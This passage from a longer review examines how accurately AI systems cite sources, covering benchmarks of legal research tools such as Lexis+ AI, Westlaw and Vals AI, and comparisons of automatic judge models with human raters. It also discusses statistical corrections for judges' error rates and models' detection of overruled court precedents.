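A citation can support a claim even if the model did not get the claim from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" based on its training, then cite a retrieved page only because it mentions Berlin. That citation is unfaithful even if the page says that Berlin is the capital. If the page only praises the city's nightlife, the citation is also incorrect.

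The researchers looked for this behavior in Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of another document, and asked the same question again. The phrase alone was not evidence for the answer, so a model that relied on evidence should have ignored it.

When the phrase was pasted into a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The share rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

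The paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting unfaithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% applies to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. Some of the relevant documents may already have supported the claim, in which case citing them was reasonable. The 12% is clearer evidence that the model sometimes matches words instead of weighing evidence, though it comes from one model, now more than two years old.

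Faithfulness hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim has support, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to fix the system. Suppose a developer removes the overruled *Harlan* from a legal database. If the model learned the forfeiture rule in training, it may keep stating the rule and cite another case that mentions it.

### Legal research tools tested in 2024

LexisNexis advertised its AI research tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested it and two Thomson Reuters tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles on legal practice by the company's own lawyers.

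The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. About 40% were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 35% were about differences between courts or recent changes in the law. The rest were simple factual questions or questions that contained a false assumption.

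People graded every answer. An answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it and "ungrounded" if it left its main claims uncited. For example, the Constitution does protect same-sex marriage, but an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for this would be misgrounded. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or the tool failed to answer. A fourth person, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85% of them (kappa = 0.77).

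| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI looked as safe as Lexis+ AI mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

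A single false statement was enough to fail an answer, which put long answers at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's averaged 219. If errors were spread evenly through the text, Lexis answers of Westlaw's length would have failed about 26% of the time. Length alone could therefore explain roughly half the gap between their failure rates, though a lawyer still has to check all of a longer answer.

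These rates also measure more than support. Rashkin's definition does not require a source to still be valid, but Magesh and colleagues counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded. They acknowledged that such a case might still help a lawyer begin researching.

### The citation that overruled its own claim

One of the questions concerned searching a car when the driver can't produce identification. Lexis+ AI answered that officers may make a limited search of places where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It said that the court had upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and it cited *People v. Lopez*. But in *Lopez* the California Supreme Court had overruled *Arturo D.*

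*Lopez* is a real case, so an existence check would pass the citation. A citator's flag on *Lopez* would not reveal the problem either, because the overruled case was *Arturo D.*, which the answer mentioned without linking to it. A careless support check might also pass the citation. A court that overrules a case normally describes the old rule first, so a program looking for similar wording could find that rule in *Lopez*. The reader has to understand that the court described the rule in order to reject it.

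In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about abortion law. It stated the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had described *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so its positive Shepard's symbol was correct, but the symbol probably made the answer look more reliable.

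Westlaw's tool often stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case. Magesh's team suspected that it wrote the answer first, added citations afterwards, and left out cases with a red KeyCite flag. If so, omitting those cases removed the warning but left the error in the answer. This would also be an example of Wallat's distinction, since the case behind the statement was missing from the citations. The team could not confirm this because the company does not publish how the tool works.

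Other mistakes were about what the court had decided, not the case's later history. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual holding in *Robers v. United States*. In a dispute over the online game *Second Life*, it presented the defendant's announcement about players' property rights as the court's ruling. Both cases were real and relevant to the question.

### How far the 2024 results can be taken

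The only Thomson Reuters product in the study's first release was Ask Practical Law AI, an awkward comparison with a tool that searches case law. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product but provided it after the results came out. The researchers tested the product in late May 2024.

The team deliberately chose difficult questions, so the 17% to 33% range doesn't estimate how often a lawyer would have encountered an error in ordinary work. It does show that retrieving real documents had not eliminated hallucinations, contrary to some of the marketing. The figures are also more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the team finished testing the first.

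### Lawyers against AI products

*VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, compared AI products with lawyers. The company collected 200 research questions from law firms and discarded one because of an error. In July 2025 it asked ChatGPT and three legal AI products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, the other 199. Lawyers answered the same questions using any research tool that did not contain generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

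The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The scores are weighted 50% for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation, so a score of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were right. An answer could earn one of the three accuracy points even if its errors made the whole response unreliable.

Graders could give two of the three points for sources to an answer whose citations were weaker than those in the model answer. The guidance counted law that a legislature had amended or replaced as a weaker citation, so an answer that relied on outdated law could still get most of the marks for sources.

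The lawyers scored lower than the AI products partly because their answers were brief. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations, they gave a short answer that left out the exceptions and cited a weak case. They scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. On a California question about selling "through an unlicensed broker", the lawyers scored 100% because they realized it concerned securities, while some of the products answered it as a real estate question.

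ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%, but it scored six points lower on average for its sources. This is some evidence that a legal database helps a tool find better authorities, even when the tool's answers are no more accurate.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders did not take part, so the results don't cover Lexis or Westlaw. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores may favor products that did well. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant was a Vals customer.

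### Newer models on a stricter test

Vals AI's newer test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), is much harder. Practicing lawyers wrote its 413 questions, and the company keeps 208 of them private to rank models. The models can search CourtListener and the web for up to three hours per question. Each question has a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, and a model gets credit only if its answer includes them all.

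On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max tied for second with 55.29%. The leader got 116 of the 208 questions right and the others got 115 each, so the order at the top could easily have been different.

The drop from 78% in the earlier report to 56% here reflects the scoring, under which an answer passes only if every point is right. A model that got each point right 94% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would pass only 54% to 57% of questions with nine or ten points. Vals chose this strict rule because a mostly right answer can look sound while omitting something critical.

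Vals also labeled questions by what made them difficult. The average pass rate across all the models was 28.4%, but it was only 20.7% for questions that required models to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagreed. The pass rate was 27.3% for questions about whether a rule was still good law or how it had changed, and Vals concluded that this kind of reasoning was not a major obstacle by itself.

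That conclusion needs some caution. The scores Vals published for individual models on these questions are all consistent with a set of only 29 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 55% of them and GPT-5.5 passed 31%, so the models differed far more than the average suggests. A 27.3% pass rate also means most attempts failed, though a model could fail by missing a point unrelated to the change in the law.

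### Finding the document and understanding it

Hellyer's main complaint was that citators found the later opinion but described its effect wrongly, and tests of AI citations show much the same pattern. In Onweller's test, the models usually found a relevant page but reported its facts correctly much less often.

Magesh's team compared each hallucinated answer from the legal tools with the documents the tool had retrieved to look for likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

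| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool fits the citator pattern, since it often retrieved useful documents but misread them. Lexis+ AI's errors came most often from poor searching. Finding some relevant document is easy, but finding the one that settles a legal question can require the same kind of judgment as reading it. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence. The tool needed to identify that issue before it searched.

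Citator editors rarely have to work out which area of law a question belongs to, because they start from the citations in a new opinion and already know which earlier cases to consider. A research tool does have to, because it starts from the question.

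## How accurate the automatic judges of support are

Reading every source behind a long AI report can take hours, so many published scores for citation support come from a judge model, a language model used to check whether a source supports a claim. The judge's mistakes affect those scores. Those mistakes matter more when someone uses a judge to screen citations before a document is released, because any bad citation it passes reaches the reader. In tests, judges have matched human verdicts between 46% and 95% of the time, depending on the judge, the material and the number of labels.

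### From an answer to a verdict

Most judges work much like SourceCheckup, a checker for medical answers that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* GPT-4 first splits the answer into statements. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic makeup had iron-overload disease, and GPT-4 split this into one statement for each sex. The program then downloads every page that the answer cites. Finally, GPT-4 compares each statement with the text of each page separately and judges whether the page supports the statement. An answer with three statements and two sources needs six comparisons.

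A statement passes if any of the cited pages supports it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models put a link after each statement and others list their links at the end of a paragraph. The rule is generous because a statement with a bad citation can pass if the model cited a supporting page for something else.

The first step can lose statements. A doctor compared 330 of GPT-4's statements with the 72 answers they came from and found that all 330 appeared in the answers, but GPT-4 had left out six others. No later step can catch an error in a missing statement. Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. In the invented *Harlan* example, "In 1988 the court held that a late landlord forfeits the deposit" is true, but it becomes false if the splitter drops the first six words.

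Downloading the page causes other problems. A web server may report success when it has sent only an abstract and a login form, and 3% to 7% of the working links in Wu and colleagues' study led to sites with paywalls. Another 1% or so of the pages were too long for GPT-4 to read, so the researchers left them out. A page may also have changed since the model read it, so the judge could reject a citation that was sound when written. Few of the links that didn't work seem to have led to pages that once existed. The researchers found old copies in the Internet Archive for no more than 6.5% of them for any model, so the models had probably invented most of the rest.

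Some judges see only a passage from the source. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems entered in TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology. A system could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. To save money, the researchers had GPT-4o and the assessors check only the first, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. If the evidence was only in the second passage, the correct verdict on the first was still "no support".

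A claim that something is absent is even harder to judge. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI-written answer stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The checker marked the claim as unsupported, but no single clause could have supported it, because confirming it means reading the whole contract.

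### Partial support

The TREC assessors and GPT-4o chose between full, partial and no support. These are their verdicts on the 6,742 sentences that the assessors labeled from scratch, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Verdict | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The human and GPT-4o labels matched on 56% of the sentences. GPT-4o was much more lenient, rejecting about half as many sentences outright. If partial support earns half a point, as it did in the TREC scoring, the sentences score 53% with the human labels and 64% with GPT-4o's. Both sets of labels still ranked the competing systems in a similar order, so a lenient judge can be good enough for choosing between systems even if it overstates how well they all perform.

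The human labels weren't always better than GPT-4o's. One answer about Taylor Swift said that Jake Gyllenhaal had not been ready to commit and that Swift's relationships with people her own age, such as Joe Jonas, had gone more smoothly. The human assessor marked this as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked it as partly supported. The excerpt printed in the paper mentions neither point, so GPT-4o's label looks more accurate.

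To study the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 sentences. This person agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.27 and with the original assessors at 0.07. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that judge models can be a reliable alternative to people. But 0.27 is also weak agreement, so the result is better evidence of problems with the original labels than of GPT-4o's accuracy.

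For another 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. These sentences covered different topics, which may explain part of the rise. But people who see a judge's answer first probably tend to keep it, so a test that uses their labels will make the judge look more accurate.

### SourceCheckup and the doctors

Wu and colleagues asked three doctors whether the source supported the statement in each of 284 pairs. SourceCheckup, the researchers' automatic judge, agreed with the majority of the doctors on 88.0% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2% on average. The researchers concluded that SourceCheckup performed as well as experts.

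Comparing those two numbers favors the judge, because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual doctors' slips. A fairer comparison uses the judge's agreement with each doctor separately, which was 85%, 88% and 81%, or about 85% on average. By that measure, the judge still agreed with a doctor about as often as another doctor did. But according to the paper's description of its methods, the doctors scored whether the judge's decision was correct. If they could see the decision, it may have influenced them, as GPT-4o's verdicts probably influenced the assessors at TREC.

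A judge might also favor text it wrote. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 on answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but warned that New Bing also ran on GPT-4. Wu and colleagues checked for this bias by having GPT-4 judge 100 pairs from Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Its agreement with the doctors was 89%, about the same as for GPT-4's own answers.

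In a separate test, doctors reviewed 110 statements that SourceCheckup had marked as unsupported and agreed that 105 were unsupported. That is high precision, but the sample included no statements that SourceCheckup had marked as supported, so the test does not measure recall.

### Newer judges

An early benchmark, *AttributionBench* (2024), tested GPT-4, a specially trained GPT-3.5 and several open models, and concluded that judging attribution automatically was "still very challenging". *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark assembled from earlier fact-checking datasets, at one four-hundredth of the cost.

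Test results from 2026 still vary widely. The legal checker in *GANDR* labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong rule. Two people with legal training labeled 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and they agreed with each other on 88.5% of them. The checker's label matched theirs on only 45.8% of the 131 claims where they agreed. It was better at the simpler task of deciding whether a claim needed attention, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 88%.

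That recall would probably be much lower in ordinary use. Qian and colleagues took equal numbers of claims from each of the checker's four labels, so it had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. Their published scores imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims and that the annotators found fault with 11 of those (31%). If the checker passed 80% of claims in everyday work, and its error rates for passed and flagged claims stayed the same as in the study, it would catch only about 39% of the problems. This estimate is rough because it rests on 35 claims, but it shows how much recall can depend on how researchers choose their sample.

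The checker was also too unreliable to decide which answers to accept. When the system had to rewrite any answer in which fewer than 95% of the claims passed, it rewrote almost every answer. This lowered the share of answers that were right and had only traceable citations from 70.8% to 48.1%.

The judge did far better in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where models backed clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Two annotators labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotations, and both confirmed all 30 that the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had marked as fully supported. Most of its errors were too strict, such as marking a claim as partly supported when an annotator accepted it in full. With only 30 claims marked as fully supported, the true error rate for such claims could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. The quotations made the task easier because the judge didn't have to find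 the relevant passage in a long document.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators who each labeled about 100 different claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first annotator 94% of the time and with the second 82%. It flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. It missed 14 of the problems that the second annotator found and raised six false alarms.

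| Test | Judge model | Judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, two labels | GPT-4 | 81% to 88% | 85% |
| Qian and colleagues, four labels | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 46% | 89% |
| *Verifiable by Construction*, three labels | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% and 91% | 91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash | 90% and 95% | 88% |

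In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted citations in five ways. Its agreement with the majority of three annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 (kappa), and the annotators' agreement with one another was at least 0.81 on a similar scale.

Automatic judges seem to be less accurate at identifying why a writer cited a source, such as to support a point or to contrast with it. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.60 between Gemini 3 Flash and the majority of three annotators on sentences by human authors, and 0.51 on versions GPT-5.1 wrote. This task is closer to that of a citator editor, who has to decide whether a court followed or distinguished an earlier case.

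### What a judge with 90% accuracy lets through

Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations (5%) point to sources that do not support them, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 14% of the citations, and about a third of those flags are right. About 0.6% of the citations it passes are bad, compared with 5% of all citations before the check. With 1,000 citations, someone who follows up every flag has to open 140 sources to find 45 problems, which is a lot of wasted reading but far less than opening every source.

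Accuracy alone doesn't show this benefit, because a program that passed everything would score 95% and the judge only 90%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from a judge that checked whether citations existed. It classified 96% of a sample of 50 correctly, but always answering "real" would have scored 88%, and a difference of four citations could easily be chance. On a larger sample with more fabrications, the judge scored 72% and the constant answer 55%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

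As with the tools that check reference lists, a judge's flags are less trustworthy when bad citations are rare. The doctors confirmed 95% of the SourceCheckup flags they reviewed, but about 30% of that model's statements were unsupported. If only 5% had been unsupported and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, roughly 70% of its flags would have been right. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, again found about 30% of statements unsupported for GPT-4o with web search, so a high share of correct flags is plausible there too.

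### Correcting a measured error rate

The judge in the example flags 14% of citations when only 5% are bad. Anyone who reported its flags as the error rate would nearly triple the true figure. If the judge's own error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of good citations that the judge passes. As shares of all citations, correct flags are sensitivity × true rate, and false alarms are (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). The flagged rate is the sum of the two, and solving for the true rate gives the formula. In the example, the true rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%.

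Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied this correction to judge models. The uncorrected rate of bad citations is too high when bad citations are rare and too low when they are common. For the judge in the example, the bias changes direction when 50% of citations are bad.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people must label a sample that the judge has also labeled, and its size limits the precision of the result. Suppose they label 100 bad citations and 100 good ones. By Lee and colleagues' basic variance formula, the corrected estimate would be 5% plus or minus about 7 points, which is too wide a range for most purposes, even if the judge had checked an unlimited number of other citations. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because most of the citations are good. Labeling 1,000 good citations instead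 of 100 would narrow the range to about plus or minus 2 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample first, then spending the rest of the budget on whichever kind of example reduces the uncertainty more.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can also make an estimate worse. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the judge is close to guessing. The correction then divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates it uses produce large errors in the result.

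A related mistake is to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on new material if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But these may change. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using error rates from another model's answers gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

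Even a small change in the judge's accuracy matters when bad citations are rare. If its specificity fell unnoticed from 90% to 85% on a new model's citations, it would flag almost 19% of them, and the correction formula would estimate that 11% were bad when the true rate was 5%. Even a perfect correction estimates only how many citations are bad, so someone still has to find out which ones.

### When the people disagree

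All of these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements. Mistakes in the labels distort the scores most when bad citations are rare. Suppose a person labels the 1,000 citations in the example, finds all 50 bad ones and wrongly marks 5% of the good ones as bad. The reference labels would then contain about 98 bad citations. A perfect judge would flag only the 50 that are actually bad, so its measured recall would be 51%.

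Some fact-checking benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used judge models to pick out suspicious examples from fact-checking datasets. Five of the paper's authors then reviewed those examples and identified 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples. The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples at this stage, but these had already been flagged as suspicious, so agreement on ordinary examples should be much higher.

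Citator studies have the same problem. Hellyer worked alone, so nobody knows how often a second librarian would have agreed. Qian and colleagues had two annotators but dropped the 17 claims on which the two disagreed, which an automatic judge would probably also find hard. Demir and Canbaz similarly left out Hellyer's ambiguous relationships.

One defense of an automatic judge is that many of these disagreements are legitimate, because careful readers can differ about whether a claim overstates its source. Publishers could defend a citator's disputed labels the same way.

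Hellyer replied, as quoted by Filevine, that the citators "present their results as fact" and can't be both reliable and idiosyncratic. LexisNexis (2024) treated its own labels as fact when it listed 114 cases on which KeyCite and Shepard's differed and counted every one as a KeyCite error. It added that KeyCite seemed weakest where a precedent required legal judgment, but a publisher has the least reason to assume its own label is right in those cases.

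The reply works equally well against a judge model that returns only "supported" or "unsupported". But, as with citators, people rarely disagree about the clearest cases. The two annotators in *Verifiable by Construction* differed on six of the 70 pairs. In five of those, they chose neighboring labels, such as full and partial support. In the sixth, one saw full support and the other saw none.

Researchers could therefore keep the disputed claims in their tests and publish each annotator's label. Readers could then see whether a judge fails on clear cases or only on those where annotators disagree.

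## Checking whether a source still stands

Tests of citation checkers rarely include overruled cases. Liu and colleagues, for example, planted errors in legal briefs, but none of them were overruled cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) does treat reliance on overruled law as a separate kind of failure. One of its sample questions is whether the undue-burden test from *Casey* still controls challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026.

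Most published tests of whether a source still stands give the model the later document that changed the source's status, so they measure how well the model reads that document but not whether it can find it.

### Naming what a later court did

Demir and Canbaz tested four models from 2025 on the 239 citing relationships from Hellyer's citator study. They scored each model on five broad labels, such as "invalidated" and "limited or distinguished", and on a longer list of detailed ones, such as "criticized by" and "questioned by". Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed ones, with 67.7%.

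Those scores look less impressive beside a simple baseline. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. On the detailed labels, a program that always answered "distinguished by" would score about 55%.

In the worked example of recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 70% of the 30 invalidated cases. GPT-5-mini's detailed results suggest that direct overrulings are the hardest to detect. The model correctly labeled only two of the six relationships in which a court overruled the earlier case itself, compared with 13 of the 18 in which a court reported that another decision had overruled it. Six is a very small sample, and some of the four misses may have been close. Still, a citator that only recognizes reports of an overruling has the same weakness as Bad Law Bot, which couldn't flag a case until a third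 court mentioned what had happened to it.

Demir and Canbaz also scored the size of each mistake, since accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. They ranked the broad labels as neutral (1), conflict noted (2), limited or distinguished (3), criticized or questioned (4), and invalidated (5). The error is the distance between the model's label and the right one. Calling an overruled case "criticized" is an error of one point, and calling it neutral is an error of four. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error on the broad labels, at 0.39.

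The scale ignores the direction of a mistake. Calling an overruled case "distinguished" counts as a two-point error, and so does calling a distinguished case "invalidated". The first mistake could lead a lawyer to rely on an overruled case, while the second mostly wastes reading time. A program could also score well by always giving the same safe answer. If the nearest acceptable label counts, a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have an average error of at most about 0.61. That is better than the 0.71 of the open model Qwen3 when its prompt included examples, yet the program would never identify an overruling.

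One mistake involved *Kail v. Heckler*, a 1984 appeals court decision. A later court said a claimant had read *Kail* too broadly. The model took this as narrowing *Kail* and answered "limited or distinguished". But the court had corrected the claimant's argument and left *Kail* unchanged, so the right label was "neutral".

Other mismatches are less clearly mistakes. A bankruptcy court wrote that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model labeled this treatment "criticized or questioned", while the reference label was "not followed". Demir and Canbaz consider both labels defensible.

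The paper contradicts itself about what the models were given to read. According to its description of the prompts, they were given only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but according to its limitations section, they were given the whole later opinion, which averaged about 7,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). If they were given only the paragraphs, someone had already located the relevant passage. An excerpt could also leave out a footnote, and Demir and Canbaz found cases where the deciding information appeared only in one.

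Gemini's 21% error rate isn't directly comparable to the 33% that Hellyer found for Shepard's or the 38% he found for KeyCite. The citators had to find the later opinion, and Hellyer counted a missing entry as a failure, whereas the models received the text. Demir and Canbaz also removed the relationships that Hellyer considered ambiguous, and their five labels are broad enough that a model could be marked correct despite a mistake that Hellyer would have counted against a citator. Every relationship in the set came from a citator's negative label, so the test can't show how often a model would wrongly flag an ordinary citation.

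### Finding the overruling in a long opinion

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on whole opinions. It used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later opinion explicitly overruled the earlier one. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long. The researchers asked each model three questions about every pair: which case the later opinion had overruled, whether it had overruled the named earlier case, and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. The answer to the last question is always no, which can be determined from the dates alone.

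| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on the second question than on the first, even though the second question gives the name. It answered "unknown" 131 times, which partly explains its score of 42%. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings, while Gemini wrongly denied only five. Editors who read every case marked "unknown" would miss far fewer overrulings with Gemini than with GPT-5, but they would have to read more than half the opinions.

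The near-zero scores at the bottom of the table are suspicious. These opinions state outright that they overrule a case, so a model that almost never found the overruled case's name may have had trouble with the setup, such as the length of the text or the required answer format. The correct answer to the second question was always "true". A program that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

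Some answers marked wrong were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and a model that named only one got no credit. Others were impossible given the dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, decided in 1925, as the case that *Garland v. Washington* had overruled in 1914.

GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of the pairs from 1954 onward but in only 35% of those from before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less, from 75% to 65%. The researchers think the models have trouble with old legal language because their training data is mostly modern. The models may also have memorized famous recent overrulings, which would raise their modern scores even if they read modern cases no better than old ones. The earliest period contains only 17 pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

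### False alarms when overrulings are rare

Free Law Project's trial did include ordinary cases, since only 149 of the roughly 1,000 decisions in its test set were overruled ones. As Gao reported in 2025, the organization gave excerpts to models that mostly dated from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one with recall above 90%, and its F1 score was above 80%. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number:

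F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Gao did not publish the false alarm rate, but these scores put limits on it. If recall was 90% and F1 was 80%, precision was 72%. The model would then have caught 134 of the 149 overruled decisions and wrongly flagged about 52 of the other 851, or 6%. The rate could have been closer to 4%, but not much lower, because only Mistral Large, a different model, had precision above 80%.

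A 6% false alarm rate is a serious problem for a citator because overrulings are rare. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) report that less than 1% of cases overrule another case. If 1% of opinions each overruled one case, and the average opinion cited ten, then one citing relationship in 1,000 would be an overruling. Among 100,000 relationships, a model with these error rates would catch 90 of the 100 overrulings and raise about 6,120 false alarms, so only about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

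The problem gets worse when the citator combines the labels into one flag, since the worst label determines the color. Suppose twenty later opinions cite a sound case. If the model wrongly reports an overruling 6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the case has a 71% chance of being wrongly flagged red. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half the alarms to be right.

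Such a model could still be useful for sorting. Editors who read only the flagged relationships would check about 6,200 instead of 100,000 and find 90 of the 100 overrulings. KeyCite's editors used a program this way in 1999. The ten overrulings the model missed would stay hidden unless someone also read a sample of the unflagged relationships.

The rate is higher per case than per citing relationship, because a case can lose its authority through any opinion that cites it. In LexisNexis's 2026 comparison, the per-case rate was about 2.5%, including reversals. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. For this reason, its researchers had the system search earlier briefs and internal documents, which included alerts about overturned cases, instead of all case law.

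### Starting from a claim

A lawyer or chatbot user often starts with a statement of the law and doesn't know which later case might have changed it. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tests systems on this problem using 6,294 claims about Supreme Court law in everyday language. A system has to find the relevant cases and decide whether each claim is supported, refuted or based on an overruled precedent.

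When tested, GPT-4o from 2024 performed worse with unrestricted web search than with no outside information, because it often retrieved cases only loosely related to the claim. Search gives a model access to the overruling opinion, but the model still has to recognize that opinion among many others on the same subject.

The labels for overruled claims warrant some caution. Language models wrote the claims from case summaries and looked for contradictions between them. To confirm that a later case had overruled an earlier one, Putta and colleagues checked whether the later case's recorded outcome was something like "reversed" or "remanded". But those words normally describe what the Supreme Court did to the lower court's judgment in the same lawsuit, not whether it overruled one of its own precedents.

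Human annotators checked the claims for the 500-claim test set and accepted about three-quarters of the overruled claims (44 of 59) and about 90% of the others. The final test set has 43 overruled claims, too few for fine comparisons. Nobody checked the 457 overruled claims in the training set by hand, so a model trained on them could learn to confuse reversal with overruling.

### When the record leaves out a replacement

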